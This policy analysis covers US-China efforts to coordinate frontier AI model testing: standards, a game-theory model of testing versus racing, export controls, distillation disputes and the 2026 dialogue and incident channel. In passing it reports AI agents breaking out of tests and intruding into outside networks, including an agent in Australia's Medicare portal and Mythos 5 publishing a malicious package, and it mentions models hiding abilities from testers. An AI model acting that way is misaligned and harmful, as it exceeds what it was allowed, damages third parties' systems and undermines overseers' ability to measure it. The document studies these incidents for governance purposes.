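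Testing in the other direction has started too. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia AI runs in China to monitor models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI cannot download the closed American models, so it relies on the access their developers offer. A body that no government controls might be easier for everyone to believe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But the index grades companies' safety practices, so a regulator could not use it in place of a test of a particular model.

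### What standards and mutual recognition can supply

International standards could settle some of the technical disagreements. The main bodies are ISO and IEC, in which American, Chinese and European experts all take part, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. A report published by NIST lists methods and metrics for testing among the areas that urgently need AI standards.

A standard for test reports would probably help most. It could require every tester to state which version of the model it used, which safeguards were on, what tools and how many tokens the model had, how many attempts the model made and how uncertain the score was. An official in Brussels could then see why two results differed. Standards can also help show that a laboratory is competent. ISO/IEC 17025 already does this for testing laboratories, and governments could build on it for AI.

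The existing AI standards do less than this. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, not what a particular model can do. CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems rather than on frontier models. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task. Any international standard based on that guidance would come later, and several new generations of models could appear before then.

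States and companies also often use standards bodies to advance their own interests, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. The researchers argue that Chinese actors have used this principle to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China that they had largely pushed through the International Telecommunication Union themselves. They consider such misuse the exception. But the American centre that would help to write testing standards has instructions to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of them, so neither China nor the United States is likely to regard the other as a disinterested expert.

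A standard also cannot settle how much danger is acceptable. Two governments could measure a model's hacking ability in the same way and still disagree about whether it should be released, because one has weaker networks to protect or more to gain from its sale.

Mutual recognition would go further than a common standard, and it already works for some other products. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed an agreement covering goods such as telecommunications equipment and medicines. It provided for each side to rely on the other's inspections of drug factories, but that part did not operate fully until 2019, even though both sides had experienced regulators and published rules. Frontier models are harder to cover because a developer can change a model or its safeguards overnight, and because the American pass mark for hacking is secret.

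It is also unclear who could make such an agreement work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, and the officials who have it lack the capacity to test. CAISI could judge whether a Chinese test was any good, but it could not commit the US government to accepting the result. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a service off the market, but its filing system gives it little practice in measuring dangerous abilities.

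Governments could more easily start by sharing warnings than by accepting each other's all-clears. If CAISI told the AI Office that a model was dangerous, the office could run its own evaluation, and a false alarm would only waste some staff time. If the office accepted an American all-clear, it might leave a dangerous model untested. Allies could therefore share warnings long before either was ready to skip a test. The United States and China would struggle to believe even each other's warnings, because each would suspect the other of trying to discredit a competitor's product. The sender could dispel that suspicion by giving enough detail for the other side to repeat the test, but in hacking and biology, both governments want to keep that detail secret above all.

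## How competition for the lead discourages agreement

Even with better tests and more trust between testers, a government that makes its developers wait for testing may still fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. A simple model from game theory helps predict when this fear will prevent an agreement.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to test their frontier models before release. If both test, each gains R from the reduction in risk and loses D from the delay. If only one tests, both gain a smaller amount, r, from the reduction in risk, because dangerous models can still come from the country that skipped testing. The country that tested also loses D from the delay and L, the value of a lead, while the other country gains L. If neither tests, both get zero.

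The table shows what one country gets when R is 10, r is 4 and D is 1. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured R, r or D.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | L = 4 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries test | R − D | 9 | 9 |
| It skips while the other tests | r + L | 8 | 11 |
| Neither tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It tests alone | r − D − L | −1 | −4 |

When a lead is worth 4, each country does better by making the same choice it expects the other to make. If the other tests, testing is worth 9 and skipping is worth 8. If the other skips, skipping is worth 0 and testing is worth −1. Both testing and neither testing are therefore stable, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune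 (2026) that global competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. The shared gain they describe includes avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on its confidence in the other. With these numbers, a country should test only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the loss from delay rose from 1 to 1.5, it would have to be more than 75% sure. A slightly longer review can therefore discourage testing between countries that distrust each other. A reliable way to check whether the other side was testing would help even if they remained hostile.

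When a lead is worth 7, each country does better by skipping tests, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, although both would get 9 if they both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a country would skip even if it were certain the other would test. An agreement would need penalties for skipping, or rewards for testing, large enough to make testing the better choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once L passes 5. If L is below 3, a country would test even if the other did not.

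The game treats each country as a single player, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. A government that signed an agreement would still have to make all its companies comply with it. The game also gives both countries the same payoffs, although one is ahead, and leaves out what a developer gains by finding faults before its customers do.

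The game is also played only once, but countries would face the choice again with every generation of models. A country that skipped testing could expect the other to skip it next time, which makes cooperation easier if each side can see what the other did. Repetition helps less if one side believes that the next generation will settle the contest for good.

### What a delay costs

METR's measurements of how fast models improve give a rough idea of D. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, or about 21% in 30 days, the longest review under the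 American executive order, and about 77% in 90 days, the period in the draft that Trump did not sign. A horizon of 27 hours, which the best public models have reached on METR's newer tasks, would grow to about 33 hours after 30 days and 48 hours after 90.

The growth rate looks fairly reliable for METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the time horizons themselves were much less certain. With that range of doubling times, growth over 30 days would be between 19% and 23%.

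The same rate may not apply to other work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a country gives up less useful ability in a month than METR's trend implies.

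Even if the rate is right, it overstates how far a review sets a developer back, because the developer can keep training its next model while government testers examine the current one. If every release came out 30 days late, customers would stay 30 days behind where they would otherwise be, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The developer would still lose a month of sales and of learning from users.

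The exception is a review that also stops the developer from using the model internally. AI now does a growing share of the work of building new AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives this as the main reason progress has sped up since the summer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If the reported American limits on employees' use of a model under review also keep it out of research, the delay comes closer to the full 21%. A government could reduce that delay by letting researchers use the model in a secure setting during testing.

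How much a delay matters also depends on how far ahead a country is. Estimates of the American lead vary widely:

- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.
- CAISI's estimate in April, based on DeepSeek V4, was about eight months.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in late November and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.
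- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the smallest on record.

The last figure can be consistent with the others, because two models that both score close to full marks on a test can still differ greatly on harder tasks. DeepSeek V4, for example, came close to GPT-5.5 in science but not in hacking.

If the United States alone delayed each release by 30 days, it would lose between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of four to nine months. A 90-day delay would use up between a third and three quarters of it. A 30-day review looks tolerable on any of the estimates given in months, but a 90-day review would be hard to defend in Washington if Mozilla's figure is right.

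These fractions hold only if China would keep advancing at the same speed, which tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) dispute in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They distinguish between what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data and what those developers get from the United States, for example by smuggling chips or distilling American models. A company cannot learn from an American model's outputs until the model is released, so delaying the release would also delay the copy. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on this.

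A delay also does little to reduce a lead's military value, because the government sees the model during the review and could use it in defence before the public launch. The loss falls mainly on the company. For a 30-day review, D is therefore probably small compared with what governments believe a lead is worth, and competition discourages agreement mostly through L.

### How rivalry enters safety policy

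Washington protects its lead mainly by controlling access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Some evidence suggests that the controls work. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to computing power, along with a shortage of capital, was holding back Chinese developers, especially start-ups.

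In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence.

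The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule restricting China's computing power. The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so Chinese officials are negotiating on safety with a department that helped write the restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It could also make testing more expensive in China, because elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities, uses a lot of computing power.

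Distillation has become a second source of conflict. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of querying American models millions of times to copy their behaviour. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation formally. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists the six companies they named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and were the core of the companies' development strategy.

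*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Developers commonly and legitimately distil their own models, or other developers' models with permission, so the dispute is about large-scale unauthorised copying. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies specified which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. These details make the accusation more credible than a general complaint, but the best evidence would be the American developers' usage logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

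The accusation matters for testing because a copy can pick up a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a test of the American original gives little assurance about the Chinese version. The accusation also puts likely partners on opposite sides. DeepSeek and Z.AI are among the few Chinese developers that have published serious work on risk management. The NSA, which signed the accusation, decides which American models need special review. An American official who proposed a joint test with either company would have to explain why the United States should cooperate with a company that American intelligence agencies accuse of theft.

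Competition limits disclosure even between American companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Two rival governments might manage a similar arrangement, but each would have to accept conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

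The United States and China also compete over open-weight models. According to the Associated Press's *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Chinese models have gained ground with American companies, and Bessent said in September that the United States needed to develop more open-source models to counter China. The American framework does not cover open-source models, so developing more of them would increase the number of capable models that developers can release without review under the framework.

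### The argument that an American lead protects safety

Amodei gives the fullest version of this argument in his essay of 12 September. He wants developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can catch up, and proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while carefully monitoring whether they comply.

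Amodei believes this can give developers more time without the United States losing its lead. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because developers linked to the Communist Party would take risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and because China could dominate democracies militarily. According to Bauschard's summary of the argument in *The Race to What?* (2026), American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

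This view has some support from CAISI's safeguard tests, in which Chinese models did worse than American models running with filters. A lead of several months is also long enough for a 30-day review, even if China does nothing in return. But the break-ins of 2026 happened at American developers, which were ahead at the time and had no need to cut corners to keep up with China, so a lead does not by itself make a company careful.

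The lead is also too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei writes could greatly reduce the danger, since the estimates above put it at four to nine months. Gaining the rest of that time would require China's agreement. Amodei accepts this, and the Associated Press quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

However, Amodei also wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. In the game, the warning about a Chinese lead amounts to a claim that L is very large. If both governments believe it, each has more reason to skip testing. His proposal for embedded evaluators would have the opposite effect by making a promise to test easier to check. Amodei has since published a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself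 among the principles the second essay proposes for legislation.

### The argument that Washington's aims are the obstacle

Chinese officials reject the idea that they should accept second place for the sake of safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while asking for measures to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open-source models, so it stands to gain from restrictions on them.

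George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. In a zero-sum contest, one side can gain only what the other loses. Chen still expected some cooperation on issues where the two countries' interests overlap.

American statements and policies give the complaint ample support. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and the November rule is meant to deny Chinese companies computing power wherever they rent it. Some American scholars also accept the basic point. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat could make skipping less attractive,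 but Beijing would probably regard it as more of the pressure it already objects to.

American policy is only part of the explanation. Export controls do not stop China from requiring its own developers to test for hacking or biological weapons before they release a model's weights, but Beijing has so far chosen not to. Stan also notes that the commerce ministry treated a personal essay by Amodei, a chief executive, as White House policy. Washington had not adopted his plan, and Trump opposed stronger regulation because he thought it would help China.

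### The argument that the race is overstated or manageable

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". One country could lead in frontier models while the other led in robotics, manufacturing or everyday use of AI. A country also needs factories, energy and trained people to turn a better model into military power, and its rival may catch up with the next release. He adds that a very large American lead could be dangerous too, because China might act before the advantage became permanent.

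The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the related belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) wins the whole contest. In the game, if a lead lasts a few months and helps mainly with sales, L is modest and both countries could find testing worthwhile. But if a government believes that the first country to reach some level of ability keeps its advantage for good, almost no reduction in risk would persuade it to wait.

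The evidence so far suggests that a lead has only modest value for most releases. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of the American frontier, and neither country has turned a better model into lasting dominance. But past releases are a weak guide if AI is starting to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, because a few months' lead could then grow instead of shrinking. Evidence that the race is overstated would also help only if it persuaded officials in both Washington and Beijing.

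Others accept the rivalry and look for ways to manage it. Asia Society's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* would have one US-China body consider both export controls and the evaluation of frontier models. Negotiators could then trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but a dispute over chips could also delay work on testing. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued that the two governments should at least share their concerns about losing control of AI and begin to discuss the pace of its development. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi needed only to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, not to reach a formal agreement.

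Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support this view. The two governments kept talking after the accusations of September, and in November, despite the new chip controls, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Bessent said that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A promise to delay the release of a commercial model would strongly affect competition. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever their governments agree about warning each other of incidents.

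## What the US-China talks have achieved on testing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2024, and their presidents discussed the subject three times in 2026. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a line for warning each other of serious incidents. They had made much less progress on testing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices, but no joint text appears to commit either government to do so.

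### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led the Chinese side.

The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's technology. Officials discussed a second round that summer but never held one, and neither government has fully explained why. The American election and the change of administration are part of the reason. The delegations had also left the meeting without a shared task, and diplomats had no authority to negotiate over export controls, the subject China cared about most.

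Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI after the Geneva talks. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise didn't require either side to reveal anything about a model, whereas even a modest exchange on testing requires some disclosure.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. A more positive commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the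 two countries.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI again on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established the dialogue and might hold another session in two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was the eighth round of those consultations, and the officials also discussed tariffs and the trade and investment boards.

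The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats to trade negotiators. This has advantages over Geneva, since the trade officials meet often and report to people close to both presidents. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt them as well. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is in charge. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

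Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York session. In talks with Trump on 24 September, he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted them to continue their dialogue, work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. The visit ended with an agreement on the dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

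### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers AI in the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

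| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
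| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
| Testing | Not mentioned in the lines on the dialogue | Not mentioned |

The most visible disagreement is over what to call the technology. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both leaders had adopted "super intelligence", but Beijing has not adopted the term. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the presidents' next meeting, in November, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. The difference matters little as long as both terms refer to the same technology. But if the governments ever write down which incidents or models their agreement covers, they will need a definition, because "super intelligence" could suggest to some readers a system far beyond today's models.

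Testing is absent from both versions. The agreed purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, is broad enough to include testing, but the two governments could also pursue that purpose for years without discussing it.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised to keep talking to the United States but said that the United Nations should have a central role in global AI governance, according to Xinhua. Exchanging testing methods is compatible with both positions. A shared threshold would be harder to agree on, because Beijing would probably want an international body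 to adopt it and Washington would refuse.

### Bessent's testing agenda

Bessent put testing on the public agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep people in charge of the technology.

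Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two governments had *agreed* to set up the incident channel, but he said only that he *expected* an exchange on testing. The Chinese texts from September and November do not mention such an exchange, so it is unclear whether Beijing had accepted it.

An exchange of best practices is also the least demanding agreement the two countries could make, since neither would have to hand over a model or a test result. Bessent did not define "advanced models" or name the dangers to test for. He did not say whether companies would take part, and the remarks Reuters reported do not include a timetable.

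Even this limited exchange would be a problem for the US government, which has not published its framework for reviewing models. Bessent could share CAISI's methods, many of which are public, but he could hardly explain to Chinese officials how the 30-day review works while the White House withholds that information from Americans. The Chinese side has more published material to share, including a national standard with pass marks and Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines for dangerous abilities.

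Officials would learn little from swapping documents that anyone can download. They would learn more from what testers seldom publish, such as how they isolate a model, how they notice that it is hiding an ability, and which of their tests have failed. After the summer's break-ins, American testers have plenty of experience with isolation to share. Discussing isolation would also be less risky than discussing elicitation, because it would help the other side prevent accidents without showing it how to get more out of a model.

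Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The fullest official account is China's, reproduced in English by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In it, Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication, prevent the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention testing, the dialogue or the incident channel.

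On CNBC the next day, Bessent said the trip's main achievements included an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by AsiaOne. The Chinese account has only the general phrase about human control and does not mention military decisions. The two governments may have emphasised different parts of the conversation, but it will be hard to hold either to a promise that only one of them describes specifically. The report of the interview does not mention the exchange on testing that Bessent had predicted ten days earlier.

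There is no public evidence that the two governments have exchanged testing practices, and it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. In September, The Korea Times suggested that the promise referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened, and its known results concern human control. If the governments meant a session of officials, the main reports of the summit do not mention one, although officials could have met without announcing it. On 24 November, an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month and did not mention a completed session.

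The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Officials could include testing in that plan, which would turn Bessent's expectation into a joint commitment. The Chinese account does not give the plan's contents or date.

### How the incident channel would work

Much more of the agreement concerns warnings than testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident. Some commentators have compared such a warning channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

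The main use of a working channel between Washington and Beijing would be to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American model breaks out of a hacking test and enters the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to computers in the United States and might reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that a company's test had gone wrong, identify the computers involved and explain how to shut the model out. Beijing could then check those details against the hospital's records, which matters because a government behind a deliberate attack would also have a reason to call it an accident.

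The governments have not said which incidents would require a warning. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the kind of notice each side would give was also unclear. The original American proposal covered only threats to national security. That might exclude an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, where investigators found no sign that the agent had reached personal data. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous patterns early, but it would also require each government to tell a rival about embarrassing failures by its own companies.

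Open-weight models make the threshold harder to write. If criminals in a third country use downloaded Chinese weights to attack an American power company, it is debatable whether the incident involves one of China's models. The Chinese developer may not know about the attack, and the American victim would probably find out first. The rule would have to specify whether the duty to warn falls on the country where the model was built, the country where it is running, or whichever government learns of the danger.

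The two governments have also not decided who would staff the channel. The US Treasury negotiated it but does not normally respond to computer intrusions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does, but in September it signed the statement accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models. China would have to choose among its internet regulator, its security services and the ministries that run the trade talks. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but neither government has explained how the military and AI channels would be connected if an AI incident looked like a military attack.

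EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about what would happen after an alert. The receiving government might have to acknowledge the message, keep it confidential or help contain the damage. The sender would also want to know whether the warning could be used against it. American officials would hesitate to describe a developer's failure if Beijing might publish it, as would Chinese officials if Washington might cite their warning to justify banning a Chinese model.

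### The record of earlier crisis lines

Earlier lines of communication between the two governments have often failed during crises. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two countries had agreed on a direct line between their leaders the year before. In April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to get an answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

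In these cases, Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 Beijing openly refused the call. A new line would not change this by itself, because the equipment was not the main problem. An AI incident also leaves a government less time to decide. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was on real systems within about an hour.

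A written notice would depend less on someone's willingness to talk. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notifications, such as notices of missile launches. Staff on each side use the link regularly, so they know that it works and what a normal message looks like. If Washington and Beijing reserved their channel for emergencies, they might never have used it before the first one. They could practise by reporting minor incidents, or by giving notice before a company runs a risky test, though advance notices would reveal more about unreleased models than either side has so far been willing to share.

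Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees the channel as a realistic first step because the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. He would begin with named contact points, a classification of incidents and procedures for emergencies. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher who doubts that official talks will do much to calm competition between companies, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but questions whether the governments will use it effectively. The history supports his doubt, but a channel that works only some of the time could still prevent a dangerous mistake.

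### Why a warning cannot replace a test

Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the agreement a good first step but points out that a notification system works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the logical next subject is what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but he sees an idea that is now American policy as an obstacle.

His argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a warning can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A warning could also come too late if a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, since the first sign of harm might be an outbreak that no one connects to AI for weeks.

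The channel would cover some dangers that a release test misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI blamed mainly on a model it never meant to release. Testers can also learn from an incident report which ability they failed to measure, and officials can use test results to judge whether a particular model could have carried out a strange intrusion. This would require the governments to exchange some technical detail with each warning, which is one reason to connect the channel to the talks on testing instead of leaving them to different officials.

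### The absence of companies and of Europe

Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan. Developers build the models, run most of the tests and are usually the first to know when one misbehaves, so a government can warn another only about what it has learned from a company. In the Medicare case, OpenAI says it did not discover a June breach until August. Even perfect communication between the two governments would not have shortened that delay unless someone had required OpenAI to search its records sooner and report what it found.

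Bessent can describe government testing practice to the Chinese, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have much of the practical knowledge, and they compete with Chinese companies. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are in a similar position on the Chinese side. The governments could invite company engineers to closed sessions on a narrow subject such as containment. They would have to decide in advance what the engineers could discuss, both to protect trade secrets and to let companies answer questions without fear of breaking export control law.

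The European Union takes no part in the dialogue, although it has the most developed public rules on the subjects under discussion. Its Code of Practice sorts serious incidents into categories, each with its own reporting deadline. American and Chinese officials could use these categories as a first draft of their own threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already accepted the categories by signing the Code.

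Leaving Europe out also creates practical problems. If an American model attacked networks in both Germany and China, Washington might warn Beijing through the new channel while the European Commission waited for the developer's report. If the United States and China later agreed on how to test for hacking, the EU might have to choose between its own methods and a standard it had no part in writing. Three-way negotiations would be slower, however, and the United States would probably resist them because it is hostile to anything resembling global governance. European officials could instead ask for the incident definitions and testing practices. Neither country would have much reason to withhold these if it had already shown them to its main rival.

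### What could follow in a year or two

An exchange of methods is the most likely next step. Bessent has proposed it in public, it needs no new law in either country, and each side can decide what to leave out. It could happen in 2027 if relations stay about as good as they were in November. The first exchange will probably consist of presentations by officials. It would be more useful if specialists from CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory attended, since they would notice when a description left out something important.

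For the channel to work, both governments will also need to agree on what counts as an incident. This may be difficult, because the definition determines which failures each must admit to the other. They could start with cases both would clearly want to hear about, such as a model that its developer cannot stop from attacking the other country's critical infrastructure, and add others later.

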